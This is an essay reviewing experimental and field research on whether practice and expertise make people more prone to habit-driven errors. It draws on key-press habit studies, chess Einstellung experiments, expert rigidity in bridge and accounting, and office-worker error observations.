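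Both sets of findings can therefore be true. Practising the steps makes people faster but leaves them with a less distinct memory of what they have just done. They get better at finding a particular step if they practise returning to it, and they may keep better track of their place if they expect to be interrupted. So experience could help someone whose interruptions nearly always come at the same point, but could make someone more error-prone if their interruptions are rare and unpredictable.

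The learned association might also cause errors. Suppose a worker nearly always takes a phone call after step four and returns to step five. If the phone rings after step two, finishing the call may prompt the worker to resume at step five instead of step three. This would be a capture error, because the familiar way of resuming would replace the correct one. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who make errors after an unusually timed interruption tend to resume at the step they usually return to.

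### From two sessions to years of experience

Altmann and Hambrick compared the same people before and after practice. This avoids a common problem in comparing experts with novices, who may differ in ability or in the work they do. Their result is good evidence that practice does not reduce every kind of error, but much weaker evidence about someone with ten years in a job.

Two sessions cover early learning, when people usually speed up most. If the harm comes from speed, it should level off as further practice brings smaller gains. The total harm could still be larger after ten years than after two sessions, but we cannot estimate it by extending the early trend in a straight line.

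Experienced people also have time to find ways around the problem. Altmann told Medical Xpress that experts who work quickly and accurately have probably worked out strategies for keeping their place. When he said that a nurse whom experience had made faster would remember less well whether she had given a dose, he added the condition "other things being equal". Even in a single 90-minute session, four of Radović and colleagues' participants kept a finger on the relevant key to mark their place. The researchers excluded them because they were not relying on memory, which makes sense in a memory experiment but removes the kind of strategy that a sensible worker would adopt.

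The laboratory tasks differ from most jobs in other ways that could make the effect look larger. In UNRAVEL, each new display contains no trace of the previous step, whereas a half-assembled machine shows how much of the work is done. The 2014 experiments also encouraged speed by asking participants who scored above 90% in a block to go faster. A worker who knows that an interruption is risky can slow down or go back to check, if the job leaves time for it.

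## Experiments that change a well-practised response

To set a familiar response against the intended one, experimenters can have people practise one response until it is fast, then make a different one correct. Drivers face a similar change when they hire a car abroad and the gear stick is on the other side. Each trial on which the old response is now wrong is a branch point, and the capture rate is the share of those trials on which people still give the old response.

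If practice raises the capture rate, people who practised for longer should give the old response more often. For years, experiments found little sign of this in humans. Hardwick and colleagues suspected that people did form habits in these experiments but had enough time to override them.

### Forcing an early response

The 22 participants learned to press a different key for each of four Phoenician letters. Everyone completed two conditions, with a new set of letters in each. In one, they practised for 4,000 trials over four days, trying to beat their own best time. In the other, they stopped once they could reliably press the right key for every letter, which took about 40 trials.

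Hardwick and colleagues then swapped the keys for two of the four letters. Participants first learned the swap at their own pace. They needed an average of 44 trials to master the new keys after the four days of practice and 40 after minimal practice, a difference so small that this test alone would suggest no habit had formed.

The next test controlled preparation time. Participants heard four tones, 400 milliseconds apart, and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared at a random moment during the tones, leaving 0 to 1.2 seconds to prepare. With less than about 0.3 seconds, people could only guess, and they hit the old key about a quarter of the time. After minimal practice, old responses became rarer as preparation time increased, but after four days of practice they rose well above the guessing rate at about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds of preparation before declining.

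Extra time removed most of the effect of practice. In the first 0.3 seconds after accurate responses became possible, the old response was 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 0.3 seconds, it was 7 points more common. Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, describe this result as showing no difference beyond 0.6 seconds, but the original analysis showed a small one even when people had between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds.

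The design helps rule out the possibility that four days in the laboratory simply changed how people approached the task. Half of the participants did the minimal condition after four days of practice with the other letters, and they showed no habit for the new ones, so the habit was specific to the letters people had practised.

Hardwick and colleagues point out that people can also have little time to prepare a response outside the laboratory, for example when a driver has to avoid a hazard. A habit that people nearly always override could then appear when an error would do the most harm.

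### Twenty days instead of four

Comparing 4,000 trials with 40 mostly shows that a habit can form. Hardwick and colleagues trained another 14 people for 20 days and 20,000 trials to find out what happens when people who already have a habit keep practising. On the forced test, this group gave the old response 10 percentage points more often than the four-day group in the first 0.3 seconds after accurate responses became possible. In the next 0.3 seconds, the groups differed by 1 point, which was not statistically significant. Five times as much practice therefore raised the capture rate further, but only when people had to hurry.

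Unlike the four-day group, the 20-day group also had trouble learning the swap at its own pace. People in it needed 76 trials on average, largely because they kept pressing the old keys. These errors were fast, so Hardwick and colleagues suspect that people had kept up the quick pace of training.

People can keep responding at a practised pace even after the task changes. *Reaction times can reflect habits rather than computations* (2017) describes people who had to plan a movement along a path, with or without a cue showing the path. Those who first did the harder version, without the cue, still started slowly once they had it, even though they could have started sooner. The shape of their movements suggested that they were using the cue and waiting only out of habit. After a procedure changes, a habit of answering fast would be more dangerous than this habit of starting slowly.

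It is less clear why the 20-day group gave more old responses on the forced test, where everyone had the same time to respond. In their commentary on the experiment, *To break a habit, timing's everything*, Courter and Ahmed take the results as evidence that practice strengthens a habit. Hardwick and colleagues favour their timing model, in which the old response only gets a longer head start over the new one. They took the model that fitted the four-day data, changed only the speed and variability of the old response, and predicted a peak in errors close to the one they observed.

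The averages don't fit this explanation perfectly. Responses to the unchanged letters, which show how quickly people could prepare a practised response, came 48 milliseconds earlier in the 20-day group. Correct responses to the swapped letters also came about 48 milliseconds earlier, so the lag between the two was about 155 milliseconds in both groups. If the new response really was ready sooner, the old one had no more time to appear, and less variable timing or a stronger habit would have to explain the extra errors. But the shift in the new response was not statistically significant, and the 20-day group, with 14 people, was too small to settle the question.

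Courter and Ahmed also ask how people unlearn such a habit. They suggest retraining participants on the new keys for many days and tracking how the new habit replaces the old one. They do not see how competition over time could by itself make the old habit disappear. If the old response always remains ready, a worker who has used a new procedure for months might still fall back on the old one in an emergency.

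### Switching and withholding

Several other groups have since repeated the main finding, that people give the old response when rushed and mostly avoid it when they have time. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* examined whether the same happens with outcome devaluation, the standard test of habits in animals. The experimenter makes the result of an action unwanted, then observes whether the animal or person keeps performing the action. The correct response is to withhold the action rather than replace it with another.

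Participants trained for six days (1,440 trials) on a game about a character called Sam. Four coloured buildings stood for organisations, and participants learned whether Sam should phone or cycle to each. The right choice earned points and a picture of either faces or landscapes. On the seventh day, one group of 28 learned that two organisations had changed their preferred method of contact. Another group of 29 learned that Sam was bored with one kind of picture, so they should stop responding to the two organisations that led to it. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

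The group that had to switch behaved much as Hardwick's participants had. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right on 89% of trials for the unchanged organisations but only 64% for the changed ones. Old responses became 19 percentage points less common over the next 0.3 seconds of preparation time, and were 28 points less common at the longest preparation times.

In the group that had to withhold, responses to the devalued pictures rose by about 4 to 7 points, rather than falling, as people got more time to prepare. Much of this rise came from two participants who seemed to be doing the opposite of what they were told. Even at the shortest preparation times, people withheld their response on about 83% of these trials.

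Time pressure has a different effect when the correct response is to do nothing. A person who runs out of time on a switching trial must still press a key, and the old one is ready. On a withholding trial, they can run out of time without pressing anything, which counts as correct. With the least preparation time, people in the withholding group also failed to respond to about a fifth of the *wanted* outcomes. Comparing wanted with unwanted outcomes corrects for these missed responses. After this correction, habitual responding fell as preparation time increased, but far less than in the switching group.

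Everyone trained for six days, so these results are about the effect of time, not practice. Participants also had only two possible responses, so any wrong key on a switching trial was the old one. This makes it hard to tell habits from guesses at the shortest times.

According to the same paper, Du and Haith (2025) also found stronger habits when people had to switch responses than when they had to withhold one. They found that extensive practice affected withholding only for associations that people had brought from outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Perhaps a response becomes hard to withhold only after far more repetition than an experiment can provide. In these tests, no one has to stop partway through a sequence that is already running, as the vi user who only wants to save must do.

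### Learned sequences under time pressure

Norman's driver follows a whole route rather than making a single response to a single cue. Frölich and colleagues tested something closer to this in an online experiment in which a learned sequence sometimes led participants to press the wrong key. A target appeared in one of four boxes on the screen, and participants had 0.6 seconds to press the key for that box. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a fixed sequence of 12 positions. Nobody told participants about the sequence, but they learned it, becoming faster and more accurate than in the blocks with a random order. Over two days, the 100 participants included in the analysis each went through the sequence about 280 times.

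On about 15% of trials, two targets appeared and participants had to choose between them. Two of the boxes paid out 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and participants knew which were which. The next key in the sequence was sometimes the one that paid better and sometimes the one that paid worse. When it was the one that paid worse, the trial was a branch point, because the sequence led to one key and the participant's goal to the other.

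| Share of choices for the better-paying key | Day one | Day two |
|---|---|---|
| No repeating sequence | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Sequence led to the better-paying key | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| Sequence led to the worse-paying key | 75.0% | 68.1% |

People got better at choosing when there was no sequence, but worse when the sequence led the wrong way. Compared with a random order, a misleading sequence lowered performance by 4.6 percentage points on day one and 15.9 on day two. The improvement from a sequence that led the right way hardly changed, going from 5.9 to 6.7 points. Over the same period, people became faster and made fewer errors on ordinary trials, so an observer who looked only at those trials would have missed this decline.

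People who gained the most speed from the sequence also tended to be the most influenced by it in their choices, and this correlation was stronger on the second day. Skill and susceptibility to capture therefore increased together, but everyone had to respond within 0.6 seconds, and the experiment cannot show what the same people would have done with more time.

When both targets paid well, people chose the next key in the learned sequence exactly half the time, as they would by chance, but when both paid badly, they chose it 64% of the time. If habit simply made that key ready sooner, people should have favoured it in both cases. How much a routine influences people seems to depend on what the alternatives are worth to them.

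### Habits behind correct responses

Counting errors can understate a habit, because people may have to suppress the old response even when they answer correctly. The preprint *Neural dynamics of covert habit activation and control in humans* (2025) looked for signs of this in a 14-day experiment with tightly controlled timing. It measured the lateralized readiness potential, a difference in electrical activity between the two sides of the brain, recorded at the scalp, that develops as a person prepares to move one hand. This signal showed the habitual response even when people overcame it and responded correctly.

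Buabang, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Neural Correlates of Habit Expression*, probably describe the same experiment. Thirty people trained for one day on some responses and for 14 days on others, and made more slips after the longer training. Those whose reactions had sped up most showed the strongest habits.

According to the preprint, people overriding a stronger habit also showed more frontal midline theta, a brain rhythm that researchers associate with effortful control. This seems to favour the view that practice makes a habit harder to override as well as faster. But a response that is ready sooner might also take more effort to cancel, so the finding could probably fit the timing model too.

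Habits can also show up as hesitation. *The Neural Basis of Habit Formation Measured in Goal-Directed Response Switching*, another preprint, found that people took longer to switch away from a response they had practised more. However, *Does time pressure reveal habits?* cites an experiment that found no correlation between this delay and the errors people made after a swap of keys, so people whose habits slow them down a lot do not necessarily make many capture errors.

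A much older experiment shows that practice can even reverse which of two responses interferes with the other. It builds on the Stroop task, in which the word disrupts naming the ink colour but the ink colour barely affects reading. One explanation is that people have practised reading far more than naming colours. In 1988 Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar tested this by teaching people to call each of four unfamiliar shapes by a colour name, such as "blue", and following the skill as it developed. They printed the shapes in conflicting colours, such as the "blue" shape in green, and asked people to name either the shape or the ink.

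Early in training, the ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape had no effect on naming the colour. Midway through, each interfered with the other about equally. After 20 days of practice, the shape interfered with naming the colour, but the colour no longer interfered with naming the shape. Participants had been able to name colours since early childhood, but training had changed how practised they were at the competing response, naming the shape.

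This suggests that the response most likely to intrude is not always the one with the longest history. Twenty days of practice on four shapes overturned an advantage that colour naming had built up over years. Recent practice concentrated on a few items may have a stronger effect than practice spread over a lifetime.

The effect of such training can also last. *Does a non practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time* (2023) notes that MacLeod and Dunbar still found the effect after a period without practice, and that in a separate experiment people who had learned to read inverted text could still do so 13 to 15 months later. Someone who has stopped using an old procedure may therefore still be at some risk of running it by mistake.

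The halfway stage, when each task interfered with the other, is difficult to explain if automaticity is all or nothing. *Control of Automatic Processes* presents a computer model in which automaticity is a matter of degree. Each task has its own pathway that training strengthens, and attention can favour one pathway over another. As shape naming gains strength, it first matches colour naming and then overtakes it. But a gradual gain in the speed of shape naming could produce much the same results, so the experiment does not settle the disagreement about strength and speed either. It also measured interference mainly as a delay, so it is better evidence of how responses compete than of how often people would give the wrong one.

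### When longer training makes no difference

Much of the older evidence that practice creates habits comes from rats. Rats that have pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing after the experimenter has made the food unpleasant, while less practised rats stop. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported the same pattern in people. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

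Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. In two of them, many participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack no matter how long they had trained. The researchers suggested that the task created habits so quickly that a single day was enough. If so, longer training made no difference because the habit was already at full strength.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that people kept pressing because they still wanted the snack. They could earn it now and eat it later, or might think that earning more snacks would count as doing well. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars that stood for real money, and after training announced that gold would now reduce the participant's earnings.

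The analysis included 107 students, of whom 55 had trained for one day and 52 had trained for three days, completing six times as many blocks of practice. Both groups pressed much less for gold after the announcement, and the amount of training made no significant difference to the drop. A further analysis grouped participants by how sharply they had adjusted. It placed 77% of those with three days of training in the group that adjusted clearly, compared with 56% of those with one day, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. If anything, more practice made people more flexible, perhaps because they understood the task better and so found the announcement less confusing. This result counts against the idea that everyone had already formed a strong habit on the first day.

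The students who adjusted least also tended to rate gold as less unpleasant, which suggests that some had not taken in the announcement. A reanalysis of two of the earlier studies found a similar relationship. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so misunderstanding may not explain every case in which people kept pressing.

Someone who continues to press because they think gold is still rewarded has made a mistake, not a slip. Longer training can make such mistakes more likely. In the game about Sam, people's knowledge of which picture each organisation led to fell from 93% to 79% between the first day and the last, probably because they could earn points without remembering the pictures. An experimenter who counts every unwanted response as a habit will therefore include some that were caused by forgetting.

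The null results conflict with Hardwick's experiment less than they seem to. Participants in those studies could press whenever they liked, and Hardwick's four-day group also showed no habit when people set their own pace. The participants also had to withhold a response, and habits have been hardest to find with that kind of change, even under time pressure. The null results are therefore good evidence that a few days of practice rarely leave people unable to stop doing something they no longer want to do, but weak evidence about people who must quickly replace one practised action with another.

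### Overtrained rats that change faster

Extra practice can also help an animal switch to a new response. In a typical experiment, a rat learns that food lies behind a black door, not a white one. Some rats stop training as soon as they choose correctly almost every time, while others continue for many more trials. The experimenter then moves the food to the white door. In 1953 the psychologist L. S. Reid found that rats with extra training learned the reversal in fewer trials. Psychologists call this the overtraining reversal effect.

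Many attempts to repeat the effect failed. It appears most often when the rat has to choose by sight, could be misled by other features of the choice, and gets a large reward. It is much rarer when the rat only has to learn to turn left or right.

Stuart Sutherland and Nicholas Mackintosh developed a well-known explanation, in which the rat learns both to attend to brightness, ignoring the position of the doors, and to choose black. Extra training continues to strengthen the attention after the choice is almost perfect. When black is no longer rewarded, a rat that has only just learned the task may stop attending to brightness and try, for example, always going left. An overtrained rat keeps attending to brightness, so once it gives up on black it quickly finds that white is correct.

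On this account, overtrained rats can learn a reversal faster and still make more of the old choices at the start. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a newly trained rat keeps choosing black for 20 trials after the change, tries other cues for 60, and needs 20 more to learn about white. An overtrained rat keeps choosing black for 30 trials, tries other cues for 10, and also needs 20 to learn about white. The overtrained rat masters the reversal in 60 trials instead of 100, even though it persists with the old choice for 10 trials longer. The effect of practice then depends on the measure used, because the extra training increases errors immediately after the change but shortens the time it takes to learn the new task.

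Hardwick's participants had little to gain from this kind of learning. They knew from the start that the letter determined the key, and they knew they were learning a new set of keys. Extra practice could make their old responses faster but could teach them little more about where to look. This may be why the 20-day group took longer to learn the swap, the opposite of what Reid found in rats. The students who trained for three days and adjusted better when gold lost its value may be closer to the overtrained rats, if their extra practice taught them how the task worked.

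## Experiments with experts on altered tasks

The longest of the key-press experiments trained people for 20 days, whereas experts have often practised for years. Researchers cannot assign people to ten years of chess, so they compare people who already differ in skill. These people may also differ in talent or in how varied their practice was, and those who keep making the same mistake may never become strong players.

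### A familiar checkmate that hides a faster one

Most of these studies concern the Einstellung effect, or mental set, in which thinking of a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water-jug puzzles. In an example from Bilalić and McLeod's *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2014), the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. You can fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

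Luchins gave people five puzzles that one method could solve, then two that could be solved by either that method or a shorter one. Over 80% missed the shorter method. The next puzzle could be solved only by the shorter method, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five puzzles.

Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet looked for the effect in people with real expertise. They used a chess position in which White can force checkmate in two ways. The smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which White gives up the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape, takes five moves. A less familiar sequence takes only three. Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* explains that players who had spotted the smothered mate seemed unable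 to see the faster one, but they found it on a nearly identical board where a bishop had moved and the smothered mate no longer worked.

*Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) used eye tracking to examine how a familiar idea keeps chess players from finding a better one. Players who said they were looking for a faster mate kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar smothered mate. A later review, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), concludes that the first idea draws players' attention towards information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, even while they believe they are considering alternatives.

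Unlike Norman's driver, these players checked whether the usual way was the right one. The check failed because the familiar idea influenced where they looked. A person can therefore follow the routine even while paying attention at the critical moment.

### The loss in playing strength

A second study, *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), measured how much the familiar mate hindered players at different levels. The 34 experts ranged from Candidate Masters, about three standard deviations above the average chess rating, to grandmasters, more than five above (the average is 1,500 and the standard deviation 200). They had unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position with both the familiar mate and a faster one. Those who missed the faster mate then tried the version in which it was the only mate. A further 24 weaker players saw only that version.

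| Level of player | Found the faster mate when it was the only one | Found it when the smothered mate was also there |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | not tested | 100% |
| International Master | 100% | 50% |
| Master | 100% | 18% |
| Candidate Master | 100% | 0% |
| Class A | 63% | not tested |
| Class B | 13% | not tested |
| Class C (average) | 0% | not tested |

International Masters who could see both mates did about as well as Class A players who could see only the faster one, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. In each case the gap in skill was three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. Candidate Masters matched average players, but both groups scored zero, so that comparison cannot show how large the loss was. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the faster one, but none did.

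Part of the loss may come from players stopping too soon. Candidate Masters looked for something faster for a median of 8 seconds before settling for the smothered mate, yet they needed two minutes on average to find the faster mate when it was the only one. Players who found the faster mate had searched for about as long as those who missed it, so Bilalić and colleagues rule out longer searching as the reason stronger players did better. That is a good argument about why players differed, but it doesn't show how many Candidate Masters would have succeeded if they had kept looking for two minutes. A rule to keep looking should help if the familiar answer mainly ends the search, but if it mainly misdirects the search, players may waste the extra time on the same squares.

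### Susceptibility and skill

Among the experts, each extra 100 rating points was associated with 3.67 times the odds of finding the faster mate. All six grandmasters found it, although they too had noticed the smothered mate first.

The researchers also gave the position with both mates to some players weaker than Candidate Masters. All of them missed the faster mate, so success does not follow a U-shaped curve in which beginners do better than middling experts. But these failures don't show how susceptible weaker players are to the familiar mate, because they may be unable to find the faster one even without it.

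A better measure of the harm is how much the success rate falls when the familiar mate is also available. By this measure, susceptibility peaks among Candidate Masters, whose success rate falls by 100 percentage points. The fall is 82 points for Masters, 50 for International Masters and presumably zero for grandmasters. It is 63 points for Class A, 13 for Class B and zero for Class C, if we assume that all players in these three classes would have missed the faster mate with both available.

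The peak arises mostly because fewer of the weaker players could find the faster mate, so the familiar one could block fewer of them. Among players able to find the faster mate, the familiar one blocked everyone up to Candidate Master and a smaller share at each level above. This share is closer to a capture rate. It must rise when players first learn the smothered mate, but after that it stays flat and then falls.

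The level of skill at which people are most susceptible also depends on the problem. In another experiment, 36 other experts had five minutes to find the best move in each of five more ordinary positions. On the four harder ones, grandmasters and International Masters found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Everyone who missed it found it once the familiar move was unavailable. On the fifth, easier position, every expert found the best move, including the Candidate Masters. Fewer than half of the Class C players did, although all of them could find it when the familiar move was unavailable.

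Stronger players more often saw the best move immediately, without noticing the familiar one. On the harder positions, grandmasters and International Masters did this half the time, compared with 9% of the time for Candidate Masters. Stronger players were also more likely to find the best move later when they didn't see it immediately.

Logan's instance theory does not easily explain why a player would see the rare move first. If stored episodes race on equal terms, the move a player has met most often should nearly always come to mind first, even for a grandmaster. Bilalić and colleagues prefer a theory in which experts store many finely distinguished patterns, so that a small detail can bring a different move to mind. Practice would then lower the risk of capture by helping experts tell the situation where the routine fails from the one where it works.

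But applying a learned exception can also become routine. In a third experiment, 12 specialists in one line of chess play knew a standard plan, and knew that it fails if a certain bishop stands on a different square. They saw a position with the bishop on that square, but with a knight placed so that the plan worked anyway. Most thought of the plan and dismissed it. Four of the five grandmasters found the right move, but none of the other seven players did.

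These results are about skill rather than practice. A rating measures how well someone plays, and two people who have played for the same number of years can be hundreds of points apart. Chess practice is also varied, since most positions after the opening are new. Bilalić and colleagues accept that chess may not be the best place to look for rigidity, and contrast it with a musician who plays the same notes every time. They conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more". Their conclusion fits Ericsson's account of experts who keep practising harder variations, but may not apply to a worker who has repeated one procedure ten thousand times.

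### Changed rules in bridge and accounting

In a 1989 study, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play bridge against a computer under new rules. Some changes affected only the surface of the game, while others altered its deep structure. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, reports that experts had more trouble than novices adapting to a changed bidding procedure. According to Bilalić and colleagues, novices had more trouble with changes to the game's appearance. This suggests that the experts' routines depended on how the game works, so changes to its appearance affected them little.

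The experts still played the altered game better than the novices. Suppose, with invented scores, that a rule change lowers an expert's score from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 50 to 45. The expert has lost four times as many points but is still 25 ahead. An employer choosing someone for a changed procedure should therefore pick the expert, but should not expect them to perform as well as before.

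Bilalić and colleagues object that new rules make a new game, in which a bridge expert is not an expert. They are right that the experiment does not show that experts are inflexible *within* their field. But a worker whose procedure has changed is in much the same position as the bridge players, so the study is still relevant to what happens when people with old routines have to follow new rules.

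The objection applies less to a study of accountants by Marchant and colleagues (1991). Their participants had just read about a tax law that ruled out certain standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly, even though the task was still accounting.

Such comparisons can be unreliable, because occupations differ in more than practice. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container. They suggested that serving drinks had taught these workers an unsuitable way of picturing the problem. But in a more controlled replication, people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

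### Baseball knowledge and word puzzles

Jennifer Wiley tested whether knowledge alone can act as a mental set. She gave people puzzles with three words, and they had to find a fourth that forms a phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Some puzzles began with a word that has a baseball meaning. A baseball fan who sees "plate" and "broken" may think of "home", which fits both. "Home" is right if the third word is "rest", but if it is "shot", the answer is "glass".

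In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) gave such puzzles to 24 students, grouped by their scores on a baseball quiz.

| Share of puzzles solved | Less baseball knowledge | More baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No baseball meaning | 50% | 50% |
| Baseball suggested the right answer | 40% | 38% |
| Baseball suggested a wrong answer | 40% | 15% |

The fans did as well as the others on neutral puzzles, so they were not worse at word games in general. They gave baseball-related wrong answers to 31% of the misleading puzzles, compared with 11% for the other group, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Baseball knowledge did not help even when it suggested the right answer. This is surprising, because if "home" came to mind so readily, the fans should have solved more of those puzzles.

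The students with more knowledge were not really experts, since they needed only 15 out of 45 on the quiz to qualify for that group. Bilalić and colleagues also point out that knowing about baseball does not make anyone an expert at word puzzles. The experiment is better evidence that familiar associations are hard to set aside than that years of practice make people rigid.

In a second experiment with 40 people, Wiley tested whether a break of about ten minutes would help. On a second attempt at puzzles they had failed to solve, people with less baseball knowledge solved more if they had taken a break first, while people with more knowledge solved more if they had worked straight through. Wiley suggests that the break did not help the more knowledgeable people because the wrong answer came back each time they saw the puzzle, so they needed sustained effort to get past it.

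Her figures for the neutral puzzles cast doubt on this explanation. Averaged across conditions, the fans newly solved 53% of those puzzles without a break and 25% with one. For the misleading puzzles, the figures were 21% and 10%. The difference was at least as large for the neutral puzzles, where baseball knowledge should not have mattered. With only about five people in each condition, these results are a poor basis for advising experts not to take breaks.

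### Why these errors are mistakes

None of these errors is a slip. A player who announces the smothered mate means to play it, and the moves go as planned. Norman's driver would admit when he got home that he had not meant to go there, but the chess player would defend the choice, which does win the game, until someone pointed out the faster mate. The player has made a rule-based mistake, which means recognising a problem and applying a ready-made solution that doesn't suit it. The accountant makes the same kind of mistake if they allow a deduction because the old rule allowed it.

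The studies still show how strongly people can commit to a familiar solution. In the time-pressure experiments, Hardwick's participants mostly overcame the old response within about a second, whereas the Candidate Masters had unlimited time and none found the alternative. This is probably because Hardwick's participants already knew the new keys. Extra time helps people override a routine if they know what to do instead, but may do little if they first have to discover it.

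### Attention to each step

Research by the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr on golf putting and football dribbling suggests that trying to prevent routine errors by paying more attention can backfire. In a 2002 study with two colleagues, they tested novices and experienced performers who either focused on the skill or divided their attention between tasks. The experienced performers did worse when they attended to each step.

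Toner, Montero and Moran (2015), who favour conscious control, agree in *The perils of automaticity* that it can badly disrupt an expert on a routine task such as dribbling a ball through a line of cones. They add that it may help novices, who still have to control the movement step by step, and experts who face unusual demands.

This finding is not evidence against checking at a branch point. A player dribbling round cones has no familiar but wrong route to follow, so these tasks measure how well people carry out an intended action, not how often they carry out the wrong one. A nurse who reads the label before an injection is attending to the choice of drug, not to how her fingers hold the syringe. Telling people to pay attention may help if it tells them which decision to check and when, but it is bad advice if they take it to mean monitoring every movement.

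Telling people where to direct their attention sometimes brings no benefit. In many studies of balance and other movements, Gabriele Wulf and her colleagues found that people do better when they concentrate on the effect of an action rather than on their own limbs. But in a 2008 study, Wulf had Cirque du Soleil performers balance on an inflated rubber disk with each of these instructions and with none. Neither instruction improved their balance, and they adjusted it fastest without one. Toner and colleagues suspect that the performers were monitoring the feel of their movements, but Wulf did not check what they were attending to.

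Musicians offer a more promising model. According to Chaffin and Logan (2006), concert soloists practise attending to landmarks in a piece, such as the start of a section, a change of feeling or a change in bowing direction. They can play the rest largely automatically, using the landmarks to confirm that the performance is going to plan and to recover if memory fails. Toner and colleagues do not report how many errors this prevents. Workers could similarly rehearse a check at the step where two procedures diverge, so that practice strengthens the check along with the routine.

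People can also correct practised movements while making them. Bilalić and colleagues cite findings that experienced typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and that expert table tennis players can adjust the bat during the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. These findings make it less likely that practice leaves people unable to interrupt themselves. But stopping within a couple of keystrokes is too late to prevent a single-keystroke error, such as a vi user typing an extra "q".

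### Testing the case against automaticity

Toner and colleagues collect examples from sport, music, dance and chess to argue that too much automaticity causes mistakes, slips and lapses. They do not claim that automaticity is bad in general, but want performers to balance it with conscious control. Most of their examples do not compare people who have practised more with people who have practised less, so those examples cannot show that practice makes errors more likely.

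The chess research does compare levels of skill, and in it the strongest players were the least likely to fall for a familiar solution. Toner and colleagues correctly cite this research to show that experts can fall for one, but they leave out the difference between skill levels.

Several other examples involve only skilled people. In one experiment, basketball players choosing a teammate to pass to tended to pick one who matched an image they were keeping in mind, even when another player was unmarked. In another, skilled dancers on a wobble board made more unwanted movements when told not to wobble than when told to hold the board steady. Toner and colleagues attribute the dancers' errors to an automatic process that monitors for failure and brings the unwanted action to mind. Neither example involves a routine strengthened by long practice, and beginners might respond in the same way.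 Some studies of instructions to avoid an error found that people overcompensated, for example by missing a putt on the side opposite the one they had been told to avoid.

Performers' reports are suggestive but are even weaker evidence about practice. One elite acrobat recalled relaxing near the end of a routine and then making an error. This illustrates how a missed check can do harm, but like the collections of everyday slips, it gives no error rate to compare with less experienced acrobats' rate.

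The closest match to a capture error is habit lag, in which a person makes an old automatic response despite intending a new one. Fitts and Posner (1967) described anecdotal cases of pilots who had moved to a different cockpit and, in emergencies, reverted to operating the controls as they had in the old one, with catastrophic results.

In Mannell and Duthie's (1975) experiment on habit lag, participants who had learned an automatic lever response made many more errors in a later task with two simultaneous responses than participants who had not. The experiment measured an effect of practice, but it only compared some practice with no practice.

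Brown and Carr (1989) came closer to testing the central claim. They controlled how automatic the task was and had people press keys in a sequence while holding digits in memory, which should have left less attention for checking. As Toner and colleagues acknowledge, Brown and Carr found none of the slips at transition points that Reason had described. Since such slips are rare, one laboratory task could easily miss them. The learned sequences in Frölich and colleagues' experiment did mislead people, but those people were under severe time pressure. Dividing people's attention may not produce many capture errors in the laboratory unless they also have to hurry.

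## Errors recorded at work, by experience

Observers who follow people through their ordinary work may record many slips of kinds that are too rare to study in an hour in the laboratory. Field studies also cover people with years of practice, who use the reminders and shortcuts they have picked up. But experienced and inexperienced workers rarely do the same tasks equally often, so a difference in their errors may reflect only a difference in their work.

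### Office workers at their computers

Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992), in *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, observed 174 clerical workers in 12 companies during their normal work and asked about their experience with computers. Experts made fewer knowledge errors than novices, but not fewer errors overall.

This supports the claim about shares, because if the total barely changes while knowledge errors decline, other kinds of error must make up more of it. It is weaker evidence that experts slip more often. Suppose (with invented numbers) that novices make 3 knowledge errors and 17 others in some period, while experts make 1 and 17. The experts make as many other errors as the novices, and their total is only 10% lower, a difference that could easily be missed if people's counts vary a lot.

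The result also depended on which of three measures of expertise Prümper and colleagues used: how long someone had worked with a computer, how many programs they knew, and how much time they spent at the computer each day. The same person can rank differently on these measures. A clerk who has entered invoices into the same program for ten years is an expert by the first measure and close to a novice by the second. The third measure has a further problem, because someone who uses a computer all day has more opportunities to make errors with it.

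Experts spent less time than novices handling their errors. In *Error handling in office work with computers*, Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues (1993) analysed 1,155 errors from a study of 198 clerical employees, who spent about 10% of their computer time handling errors. For more than 11% of the errors, people turned to a colleague, a manual or some other source of help, even though most of the work was routine.

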